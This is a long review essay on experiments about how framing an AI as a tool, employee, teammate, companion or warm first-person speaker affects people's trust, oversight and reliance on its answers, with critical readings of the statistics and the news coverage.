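The figures in the paper use 90% intervals, which are narrower than the customary 95%. The published standard errors imply 90% intervals of roughly 1 to 12 points for the fall in F1 and 10 to 34 for the rise in review requests. At 95%, the F1 interval nearly reaches zero. The contrast with other firms is significant at the 1% level for review requests and at the 5% level for F1, but only at the 10% level for the two accountability shares. In a group this small, the F1 estimate had to be at least about 6.5 points to be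 significant at the 5% level, so a significant estimate of 7 is probably too high if the true effect is smaller.

The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but outsiders cannot tell whether they planned this comparison before they saw the data. The public entry, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the outcomes and the three characteristics on which the researchers balanced the groups. The organisation chart is not one of those characteristics, and the entry does not mention a chart subgroup. The full analysis plan, which might specify one, is private. This matters because a researcher can split managers in many ways, and some splits will look significant by chance.

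Some details support the researchers' interpretation. They asked about organisation charts before the experiment, so the ALEX-3 description could not have influenced the answers. The four outcomes also changed in directions that fit one explanation, although they came from the same few people, and the way the accountability shares were measured made them partly offset each other. The same pattern did not appear when the researchers instead split managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in the technology industry, or by firm size.

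But companies were not randomly assigned to put AI on their charts. Middle managers made up 43% of the managers at companies that did and 30% at the others, and the additional breakdowns did not cover seniority. A junior manager may be quicker to pass a document on for reasons unrelated to the chart.

### What else differed between the descriptions

The descriptions differed in more than whether they called the AI a tool or an employee. Finance managers in the tool group read that "you used an AI tool" and that they had recently started using it. Those in the ALEX-3 group read that their AI employee had drafted the documents, had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart.

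Any of these details could have changed how people reviewed the drafts. The manager is the author in the first description and a supervisor in the second. Six months on the team could also suggest a track record, which a recently adopted tool lacks. The sentence about the chart would mean most to managers whose own firms have such charts, which might explain the subgroup result even if the word "employee" had no effect. To isolate the effect of the noun, a study could describe either "an AI tool" or "an AI employee" as having spent six months on the same team and drafted the same documents.

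The human employee, Alex, was also a direct report of six months who appeared on the chart. If those details alone made managers careless, or if the word "employee" did, managers should have been careless with Alex's drafts too. Across all managers, F1 was practically the same for Alex's drafts and the tool's. In the chart subgroup, the estimates for Alex went in the opposite direction from those for ALEX-3, with F1 up 5 points and requests for review down 14. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as a new kind of worker, which they supervise less well than a tool or a human subordinate.

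The statistics support this conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests. To gain precision, the main model lets the effect of the "AI employee" description differ between firms with and without AI on the chart, but assumes the effect of the "human employee" description is the same in both. As a result, in the chart subgroup, the model compares ALEX-3 with a blend of the tool and human groups rather than with the tool group alone.

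The assumption cannot hold for the accountability assigned to the AI. In the tool group, managers at firms with AI on the chart gave the AI 19 points and other managers gave it 12. In the human group there was no AI to blame, so the AI received zero points at both kinds of firm. The model averages these gaps of 7 and zero points, which in effect sets the tool-group baseline for managers at firms with AI on the chart at about 15 points instead of 19. Measured from 19, the rise of 8 points shrinks to about 5. A similar correction would roughly halve the 9-point fall in managers' own accountability and reduce the F1 and review results by less.

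The researchers also reran the model with the human group as the baseline and reported the same differences for the chart subgroup, −0.084 for F1 and 0.251 for review requests. The figures match exactly because changing the baseline only rearranges the same model, so the rerun adds no evidence that ALEX-3 differs from Alex. A model with a separate estimate for each of the three descriptions at each kind of firm would test this difference properly, but its intervals would be wider.

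### Responsibility and second reviews

The researchers' explanation resembles the older idea that people who work with a machine share responsibility with it. They use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between the party people blame and the party an organisation can hold to account. A company can retrain, demote or dismiss a human employee who makes mistakes, but none of this works on software. One manager told them that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, but also that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports that at another manager's organisation, which has an agent called Kevin, people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

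Interviewed for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles compared AI to a spreadsheet. People blame themselves for a mistake they make in a spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually decide that Steve had made it. She thinks managers felt that checking was "already not my job", not that they were impressed by ALEX-3.

The results fit a drop in effort better than a rise in trust. Managers in the ALEX-3 group were no more confident about signing off on the documents, including at firms with AI on the chart. In that subgroup, precision also appears to have fallen by about 8 points from 70, and recall by 7 points from 37. If managers had only become more willing to accept the drafts, they would have flagged less, but there would be no obvious reason for a larger share of their flags to be wrong. Less careful reading would explain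 both. But the paper has no results on how long managers spent on each document, so the drop in effort is an inference.

The fall in recall means that overreliance, the share of errors that managers missed, rose from about 63% to 70%. Underreliance is unknown because the scoring did not count the correct passages that managers left alone.

The increase in requests for review is harder to judge. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, called it "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. But the reward favoured asking for help when a manager had caught fewer than half the errors, as most probably had. At firms with AI on the chart, the ALEX-3 description made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to ask. Their own reviews were also worse, so they were more often right to want another one.

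By a rough calculation, the extra requests for review could make up for the additional missed errors. With the tool description, managers in the subgroup caught 37% of the errors and half of them asked for another review. With ALEX-3, they caught 30% and 72% asked. Suppose the second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, and managers who ask for another review catch as many errors as those who don't. Then about 49% of the errors would be caught under either description, but with ALEX-3 the company would pay for 44% more second reviews.

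This assumes there is a second reviewer. The owner with the contract summary may have nobody to pass it to, in which case the wrong notice period stays in the summary.

For companies that want AI employees anyway, Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who answers for each agent's work and setting minimum standards for review. These recommendations follow from their account of responsibility, but the experiment did not test them. A useful fourth group would have read about ALEX-3 and been told that they alone would answer for its errors.

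### Sixteen per cent, eighteen per cent and the missing subgroup

News of the study spread quickly after the researchers described it in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a short summary of that article, reports that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when they reviewed an AI employee's work. O'Donnell (2026) repeated the figure in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, written for *MIT Technology Review*. The March 2026 paper, however, gives the figure as 16%.

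The 16% comes from dividing the fall in F1, 0.069, by the tool average of 0.44. "Fewer errors" sounds more like recall, but dividing the March fall in recall, 0.071, by its tool average of 0.37 gives 19%. Neither calculation gives 18%, so the magazine article's figure may come from a slightly different analysis. Dunham describes a July version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, in which the fall is again about 16%. A Japanese blog post, AIオジイLab.'s *「AI社員」って何さ。給料も払ってないのに* (2026), relays a news report of 4 December in which it is 17%. In that report, there is still no large difference across all managers, and the rise in review requests is still 22 points. All of these percentages are well within the study's margin of error.

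A more serious problem is that many accounts don't say that the effect appeared only among managers whose firms already list AI agents. Krass and Dunham both explain this, but BCG's summary refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers and applies the 18% to managers in general, as does O'Donnell. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse*, an article from a consulting firm, does the same with the 16%. An 18% fall across all managers would mean a loss of almost 9 points of F1, but the experiment rules out an average loss of much more than 4.

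Some coverage also mixes up the survey and the experiment. Rogelberg writes that participants in the AI-employee group were 7% more concerned that AI would replace them and had 10% less trust in how their workplaces would use it. On their institute's website, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also present lower trust and a weaker professional identity as findings of a randomised experiment. In the March paper, the ALEX-3 description had no detectable effect on worries about job security. Its findings about trust and professional identity are correlations from the survey, between how leaders talk about AI and how managers feel about it. Leaders who call AI a teammate may make their staff anxious, but firms that plan to replace people may also be more likely to talk this way.

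## Experiments that present AI as a machine, tool, teammate or companion

People pick up general ideas about language models from news stories, advertising and explanatory videos, and bring them to whichever assistant they use next. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such ideas by showing people videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led viewers to attribute more mental capacities to the models, but these viewers agreed with an AI's answers about as often as everyone else did. The machine video made viewers less willing to accept self-contradictory answers. Half of those answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the extra caution helped them.

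The researchers described language models in general through an animated narrator. Theta, the fictitious assistant whose answers people later judged, did not describe itself.

### What the videos taught

The videos follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a complex system by its physical workings, by its purpose, and by the intentions people attribute to it. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word of a text and picks from the most probable candidates. The tool video listed uses such as summarising and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and showed the model as a robot instead of a labelled box.

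These videos are a much stronger intervention than a role label, and their effects are harder to interpret. In Lee and See's terms, the machine video gave people information about process and the tool video gave them information about purpose. Someone who has just learned that a model samples from likely words has a reason to expect an incoherent answer, whether or not anyone calls the model a machine. None of the three scripts warned that models get facts wrong.

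### More mind, less trust

In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 US adults without a background in computer science watched one of the videos or no video. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other three groups. The researchers sorted the capacities into three categories with a statistical method that groups items people rate similarly.

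| Rating from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

Even after the companion video, most people did not think that models have feelings. But the increase remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so people were not just repeating the script.

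Trust in the models' output followed a different pattern, and was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). As expected from videos full of tips, people who watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who watched nothing. If trust scores predicted reliance well, tool viewers should have accepted the most answers and companion viewers the fewest.

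### Eight questions with Theta

In August 2025, the researchers showed the same videos to a new sample. This second experiment included 604 people, counting those who watched no video. Each person answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words from Theta. The researchers had generated these answers in advance with GPT-4o.

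Half of Theta's answers were right and half were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One answer, for example, stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government has banned diving there, and then that tour companies take divers to it.

Chen and colleagues counted a person as relying on Theta when the person's answer matched Theta's. People did not answer before they saw Theta's response, so this measure includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it.

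| Video | Agreement with Theta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 71.5–80.5% |
| Machine | 75.1% | 69.6–79.9% |
| Tool | 74.4% | 68.9–79.3% |
| Companion | 76.6% | 71.3–81.1% |

Tool viewers, who were expected to trust the output most, agreed with it least often, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.487). The experiment rules out a large effect better than a small one, because each group gave about 1,200 answers, which puts the margin of error for a difference between two groups at 3.4 percentage points or more.

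Contradictions had a much larger effect than the videos. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the self-contradictory ones. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement fell by about 30 points, from 87% to 57%. Judging by the published averages, it fell by about 20 points among everyone else. The difference between the groups was significant in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.012). About three of the ten extra points came from machine viewers' slightly higher agreement with the consistent answers, and the rest from their lower agreement with the contradictory ones.

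### Whether the caution helped

The paper doesn't report accuracy for each video. Across all groups, people were right 45.1% of the time when Theta's answer was consistent and 44.9% of the time when it contradicted itself, even though they rejected far more of the contradictory answers.

This follows from the design, because Theta was right half the time whether or not it contradicted itself. At that rate, accepting fewer answers, right and wrong alike, leaves accuracy unchanged. The machine video could have improved accuracy only if its viewers rejected wrong contradictory answers more readily than right ones. The researchers did not test for this in their model, because they had chosen questions whose answers people were unlikely to know.

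An accuracy of 45% is worse than guessing. People agreed with about 71% of Theta's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Chen and colleagues suspect that people already had mistaken beliefs about these questions.

Contradictions are probably more informative in ordinary use than in this experiment. If a summary gives the notice period as 30 days in one paragraph and 90 in another, at least one figure is wrong, and the reader can check the contract. Theta's answers had no sources. People seemed to notice the contradictions, since they spent about 20 seconds longer on those answers and wrote a follow-up question 43% of the time instead of 22%, but nobody answered their questions. A machine framing might therefore help more when readers can investigate an answer they doubt.

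Presenting the AI as a machine would do little to help users catch the original error in the contract summary. A summary that says 30 days throughout is wrong but consistent, and people who viewed the AI as a machine accepted 87% of consistent answers.

### Whether seeing a mind predicts reliance

In an exploratory analysis, people who credited language models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of agreement by about 18%. Crediting the models with emotional capacities made no detectable difference.

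This link is compatible with the companion video having no detectable effect on agreement. In the first experiment, the video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. If the link is causal, an increase of that size should raise agreement by about 1.6 percentage points. Companion viewers agreed with Theta about 1.5 percentage points more often than the average of the other groups, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. A role that makes an AI seem to have a mind may therefore increase reliance, but probably not by much.

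In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) looked at the same question with a better measure of reliance. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Everyone read the same introduction to ChatGPT, so the study compares people who already held different beliefs about it.

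When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT 25 points higher on a 100-point scale of intelligence, which covered capacities such as memory and reasoning, switched roughly 8 percentage points more often. Ratings of experience, which covered states such as happiness and fear, had a weak negative relationship with switching. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts.

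The researchers also asked participants how likely they thought it was that ChatGPT was conscious. Those who thought it more likely said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (r = 0.25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (r = −0.10). Using questionnaires alone would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about behaviour.

This frequent switching barely improved participants' accuracy, which was 62.7% before the advice and 63.1% after it. They therefore changed right answers to wrong ones almost as often as they changed wrong answers to right ones.

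The balance between intelligence and feeling may differ for other kinds of advice. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 interactions with language models. Perceived warmth, competence and cognitive empathy all predicted trust, and on personal topics such as relationship advice, people felt more connected to the model and found it more human. The study collected ratings and did not record who followed the advice, but population quizzes are also a poor guide to how people act on a companion's advice about a divorce.

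### Calling an AI a "teammate" on paper

The companion video contained several minutes of argument, whereas a company that introduces an "AI teammate" may use only that word and a short description. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, *Human Factors*, June 2026) tested this shorter kind of introduction with written scenarios in which a new member joins a team. Participants never used an AI, and the study measured only their attitudes and stated intentions.

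In one experiment, 485 undergraduates read about a newcomer who was either a person or an AI, and who was described as either a "teammate" or a "support". They rated the AI's agency, its capacity to plan and act towards goals, at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.062). The label did not significantly affect whether they thought the AI could feel anything, or how they saw the human newcomer.

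The contrast between "teammate" and "tool" was stronger. Among 505 other undergraduates, an AI "teammate" seemed to have more agency and feeling than an AI "tool", but that did not make people keener to use it. The study measured acceptance by usefulness, ease of interaction and intention to interact, and the label had no significant overall association with two of these three measures.

*What's in a Name?* explains this as two effects that partly cancel out. Students who saw more agency in the AI also thought it more useful, which favoured the "teammate" label. But among students who saw equal agency and feeling in the AI, those who had read "teammate" rated it 0.27 points less useful and were 0.35 points less inclined to interact with it. The researchers suggest that the word may make people worry about their jobs.

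This explanation is uncertain because the experiment randomly assigned labels but not how much agency people saw, and people who see agency in software may differ in other ways. The negative effect also did not appear consistently across the paper's studies. In a survey of 751 employees who used AI at least weekly, those who already thought of their AI as a teammate were more positive about it, but they may think of it that way because it works well for them. Hoffa's article for Purdue University, *Teammate or tool?*, quotes Harris-Watson as saying that research has not yet shown any benefit from calling AI systems teammates.

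Calling an AI a teammate rather than a tool sometimes does not change how people see it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, had 217 people imagine a working day in recruiting or science. About 150 of them read about an AI described as either a tool or a teammate, and the others read about a human assistant. On a scale from 1 for a tool to 100 for a teammate, people placed the "teammate" at 31 and the "tool" at 28, both nearer the tool end. The difference was well within chance.

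After finding no difference between the groups, the researchers examined participants' own views of the AI. Those who saw it more as a teammate reported more team cohesion, the sense of belonging together and wanting to work together. The correlation was 0.80, high enough that the two questionnaires may have measured nearly the same thing, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. One asked whether the person and the AI formed "a social unit", the other whether they had a good relationship. The paper's summary states that perceiving an AI as a teammate "leads to" higher cohesion, but a correlation cannot show that one caused the other. The study also did not measure whether participants who reported more cohesion would have accepted a wrong answer.

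Stating an AI's capacities seems to have more effect than implying them with a noun. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) described an AI to 2,702 people in four experiments as autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more than calling it autonomous to make people attribute a mind to AI and feel moral concern for it, whereas calling it autonomous made AI seem more threatening. These experiments, too, measured only attitudes. They suggest that "companion" and "AI employee" could provoke different reactions even if both make an AI seem more human, because "companion" implies feeling and "AI employee" implies acting independently.

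### Earlier experiments on promised skill and kindness

Researchers tested descriptions of chatbots before today's assistants existed. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told people that a travel bot was "modeled after" a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler. The professional and the executive suggest competence, and the professional and the toddler suggest warmth. The bot was really a hired person who did not know which description the user had read.

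Among 140 participants, describing the bot as competent raised expectations and then lowered satisfaction. Before the conversation, people who had read a competent description expected the bot to be more usable (3.10 out of 5, against 2.41). Afterwards they rated it less usable (3.58 against 4.02) and were less willing to keep using it (3.42 against 4.25). The level of promised competence accounted for about 12% of the variation in that willingness. People seemed to judge the bot against what the description had led them to expect, so they may have been more impressed that it could book a flight when it was described as a toddler.

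In a follow-up with 120 people, most of the benefit came from the lowest expectations. Willingness to keep using the bot averaged 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional, with no significant differences among the more competent descriptions. In a third study, however, 80 people who only read the descriptions were more willing to try a competent bot than an incompetent one (2.95 against 1.50).

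This gives a maker a reason to advertise its assistant as an expert and then have it introduce itself as a beginner. Khadpe and colleagues propose nearly the same thing, a bot that tells users early on that it is still learning, but they did not test it. Such a statement might keep users patient after an error without making them better at noticing one. Explanations of an aid's mistakes had a similar effect in the camouflaged-soldier experiments.

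The descriptions affected people's conversations less than their opinions. The kinds of words people used did not differ significantly between the groups, but people wrote more to the "warm" bots (an average of 101 words, against 82) and spent about four minutes longer with them. The experiment could not measure overreliance because the human behind the bot was competent and gave answers from a prepared database.

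In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told people that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Everyone then talked to the same AI, which offered mental health support. People who believed it cared about them found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Zewe reports in an MIT News article, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, that the descriptions also changed how people communicated with the AI. The study did not test whether people acted on bad advice.

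### Why beliefs move more than behaviour

Labels and descriptions change what people believe about an AI more reliably than they change what people do with its answers. In the video experiments, the companion video raised mind attribution by about 0.4 standard deviations and agreement with Theta by about 0.1, though the true effect on agreement could be zero. These are rough estimates calculated from the published averages. Similarly, in the ALEX-3 experiment, the description changed some of the managers' opinions but not, on average, how many errors they found.

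Part of the gap between the questionnaire and behavioural results may come from how researchers measure each. Behaviour is measured with eight two-option questions, which give a less steady average than forty ratings, so an equally large effect on behaviour would be harder to detect. Participants also answer questions about the subject of the description minutes after reading or watching it, and agreeing with it has no consequences for them.

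But answers also contain far more information than labels do. Agreement changed by 23 points depending on whether Theta's answer contradicted itself, about fifteen times the gap between people who watched the companion video and everyone else. Someone deciding between the Moon and the Mariana Trench has a paragraph of reasons to read and perhaps a hunch of their own, so what a narrator said about language models in general may have little effect on their choice.

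A companion description can also have opposing effects. It raised cognitive ratings, which are associated with more reliance, but lowered trust in the output compared with the tool video. It also raised emotional ratings, which had no detectable link with reliance in one study and a slightly negative link in another. The machine video had a clearer effect on behaviour, possibly because viewers learned something they could apply to the answer they saw.

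These experiments may still underestimate the effect of a description in ordinary use. Theta's answers were fixed, and the people behind the travel bot had instructions to stay neutral. Such controls help isolate the effect of the description, but they also keep the AI from adapting to the user, as a language model normally does. Someone who expects a friend may write in a friendlier way and get friendlier replies, and over time the conversation could become quite different from one with a user who expects a tool. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of a feedback loop in which the user and the AI reinforced the user's initial idea of the AI, and the description had a stronger effect with their more sophisticated AI model.

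## Experiments on first-person speech, greetings and warmth

Researchers have also varied the assistant's use of first-person pronouns, how warm it sounds and how competent it seems. Many studies change several of these together. A phrase like "I'm so glad you asked!" contains a first-person pronoun, sounds warm and may also make the assistant seem more capable.

When researchers test first-person speech and greetings separately, an assistant's use of "I" has no consistent effect on how people rate its answers, and a greeting has a very small effect on how much they rely on it. In an experiment that recorded people's behaviour, warmth led them to agree with more wrong answers, but it seems to have increased agreement with right answers about as much. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers scripted or prompted the words, but users read or heard them as the assistant's own.

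### A warm chatbot with the web one click away

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants, which passed a similar and more famous test five years later.

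Half of the design varied the chatbot's voice. Some participants used a neutral chatbot and others used a warm one. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral answers and contained the same facts. Each one opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

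The table shows how the warm chatbot changed people's behaviour compared with the neutral one. The estimates are in log-odds, a scale on which an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

| Outcome | Effect of the warm chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | +0.72 | 0.030 |
| Agreeing with a right answer | +0.66 | 0.057 |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.347 |
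| Answering correctly, all questions | +0.18 | 0.225 |
| Visiting an ordinary website | −0.59 | 0.502 |
| Visiting another AI source | +0.24 | 0.751 |

For a typical participant in the researchers' model, an increase of 0.72 raises agreement with a wrong answer from about 35% to 53%. That would be a large effect, but the 95% interval around the 53% figure runs from roughly 37% to 68%. The estimate also depends on the model's adjustment for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot. They reported this after answering, so a warm voice could have changed that opinion too.

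Warmth raised agreement when the chatbot was wrong, which is the result Yazan and colleagues emphasise. The estimated effect when it was right was almost the same, though it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Together, these results look more like a general rise in acceptance than a particular tendency to accept errors from a warm chatbot. Like Theta, the chatbot was right half the time, so a general rise should barely affect accuracy, and the experiment found no significant change.

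People agreed with more of the warm chatbot's wrong answers but did not get significantly more questions wrong. One reason is that each question had four options, so some of those who agreed with the chatbot might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a drop in accuracy, since estimated accuracy on those questions was lower with the warm chatbot.

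The contrast between the chatbots was also modest. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which is above the midpoint even though the researchers had not told the neutral chatbot to be friendly. The experiment therefore compared a fairly warm assistant with a very warm one, and a terse, impersonal assistant could produce a different result.

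When the researchers asked participants how they had decided what to believe, only seven mentioned the chatbot's manner, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth influences people without their noticing, making them more likely to side with the chatbot when their sources conflict. This is possible, but the extension recorded only which pages people opened, not their content, so nobody knows how often participants faced such a conflict.

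### Who checked the answers

Warmth did not predict whether people checked. Personal habit mattered far more. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited an ordinary website for every question, and 63 never visited one.

The strongest measured predictor was trust in chatbots. People with higher trust were less likely to open an ordinary website or consult another AI tool, and more likely to message the chatbot, which meant asking it to confirm its own answer. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after six rounds with an unreliable chatbot, which could have influenced their scores. People were also more likely to open an ordinary website when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. This belief led them to reject both wrong and right answers.

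People did not check wrong answers detectably more or less than correct ones (p = 0.922 for ordinary websites), and visiting more websites did not make them more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools answered more questions correctly, although they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

The questions help explain why the web helped so little. The researchers chose them because chatbots often fail on them, usually where sources conflict or a detail in the wording is easy to miss. The owner of the firm has an easier question, because clause 9 of the contract settles the notice period. The sample may also have been unusual. Most people who abandoned the survey did so when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording their visits.

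### The opening of an answer

In an earlier experiment, reported in *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. The players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the opening of an agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", without the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Relying on the agent gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored nothing.

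Both agents used the same expressions of confidence, but one began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" Each player met both agents, so the researchers could compare each player's choices with that player's own baseline.

The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% on average and of its competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. If the last figure is in percentage points, that is about 13 extra decisions to rely among the roughly 750 replies that began with a greeting. "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance the most, by 2.9%, and "I'm here to help" had almost no effect.

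Even 1.7% may be partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues mark the average as statistically significant, but in another experiment in the paper they ran the significance test on 1,000 resampled values for each agent, which makes nearly any difference look significant. If they tested the greetings the same way, the result is much less certain than it appears.

The game should have made greetings more influential, because players had little else to go on except how confident the AI sounded. Expressed confidence had a much larger effect than a friendly phrase. In an experiment covering five subjects, people relied on 83 to 90% of the openings that expressed certainty and 6 to 15% of those that expressed doubt.

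The same paper reports a much larger difference in reliance, 30%, between players who thought the greeting agent more competent and players who thought it less competent. This is not the effect of the greeting. The experiment did not assign these opinions at random, so players who already thought well of AI may have both rated the agent highly and relied on it more. Perceived competence was the best predictor of reliance, ahead of warmth and human-likeness, but we cannot conclude from the experiment that raising it would raise reliance by 30%.

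Players never saw an answer, so they could not notice a wrong one. The game measures how willing they were to delegate a question, which is closer to the owner's decision to ask for a summary than to the later decision whether to believe it.

Users seem to prefer human-like greetings. *HumT DumT* (2025), which scored how human-like language models sound, found that the replies people preferred were about 4% less human-like overall than the ones they rejected. For greetings, the preferred replies were 3% more human-like. These are preferences between texts, and someone can prefer "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query" without believing more of the answers that follow.

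### Saying "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) is the cleanest test of the first-person pronoun. In the experiment, 2,165 US adults put 20 prepared questions to what looked like a language model. The answers were identical except that they began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". In half of the conditions, a synthetic voice also read the answer aloud.

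Participants judged how accurate each answer was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and human-like the system was. Averaged over all topics, the system's use of "I" had no detectable effect on any of these ratings.

Using "I" did have opposite effects on two topics. People rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky with "I", and answers about careers as less accurate and more risky. Cohn and colleagues had not proposed a theory that predicts this split, and testing five topics on several outcomes creates many opportunities for a chance finding. If the effect is real, the medication result is concerning because a wrong answer about medication can do serious harm.

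Speech had a clearer effect. Adding the voice made the system seem more human-like, by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and made its answers seem more accurate. It had no detectable effect on overall trustworthiness ratings or, in general, on whether people said they would check the answers.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 1,530 US adults. Speech again raised perceived accuracy, and "I" again had no general effect. Members of Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, gave the system lower ratings for trust, accuracy and human-likeness than older people did, but the effects of the pronoun and speech did not differ between generations. The two papers share a design and three authors, so they provide weaker evidence than two independent studies would. Participants did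 not have to act on an answer in either study.

The word "I" may have only a weak effect because users have seen it so often that they no longer notice it. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o used first-person pronouns far more often than it showed other signs of personhood. In guidance for its voice assistant Siri, cited by Cohn and colleagues, Apple told developers to avoid personal pronouns, but these experiments give little reason to expect that removing them would make users more careful.

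However, "Here's what I found" is a mild use of the first person. It presents the assistant as someone who fetched the information, while "I've read your contract and I'm a little worried" implies much more. The first person may also have a different effect when the assistant expresses doubt. Zhou and colleagues cite a medical study in which people relied less on answers hedged with a personal pronoun than on answers hedged without one.

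### Describing a system as a thinker

Like pronouns, verbs such as "knows", "believes" and "decides" can make software sound human. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested how such verbs affect trust in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They wrote short pitches for 16 fictional products, each in a human-like and a plain version, and asked 954 people to choose between pairs of them. The experiment therefore concerns how a maker or journalist might describe an AI, not how an AI describes itself.

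When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants had no overall preference. They chose the human-like description 51% of the time, a difference from 50% that could be due to chance. In the first of two studies, however, they chose descriptions that presented the system as a thinker 56.5% of the time.

That result did not hold in the second study, in which Inie and colleagues moved each kind of wording to different products. Participants now chose the thinker descriptions 49.8% of the time. For recommender systems and personal assistants, which had the thinker descriptions in the first study, participants still chose the human-like description more often (about 55%), although it now stressed agency instead of thought. The first result was probably due more to the products than to the verbs.

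The participants' comments support this. Many said they had picked the product that could do less damage, such as an AI that transports goods rather than people. In a choice like that, the difference between "decides" and "calculates" matters little. The study also measured stated trust, not reliance.

### Warmth and competence

People might accept a warm assistant more readily because they like it or because they think it is better at the job. To separate these explanations, Kadambi and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and competence independently. In this part of their study, 58 people talked to versions of the chatbot instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each.

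Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Warmth raised human-likeness by 1.3 points, and competence had no significant effect on it. The large effect of competence on trust is partly reassuring, because the less competent versions gave worse answers and deserved less trust.

Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came from raising it from minimal to medium, and more warmth after that had no detectable effect. This fits the modest findings elsewhere. Today's assistants are already friendly by default, as the ratings of the "neutral" chatbot in the web experiment suggest, so most studies compare two levels of warmth in the range where more warmth barely changes trust.

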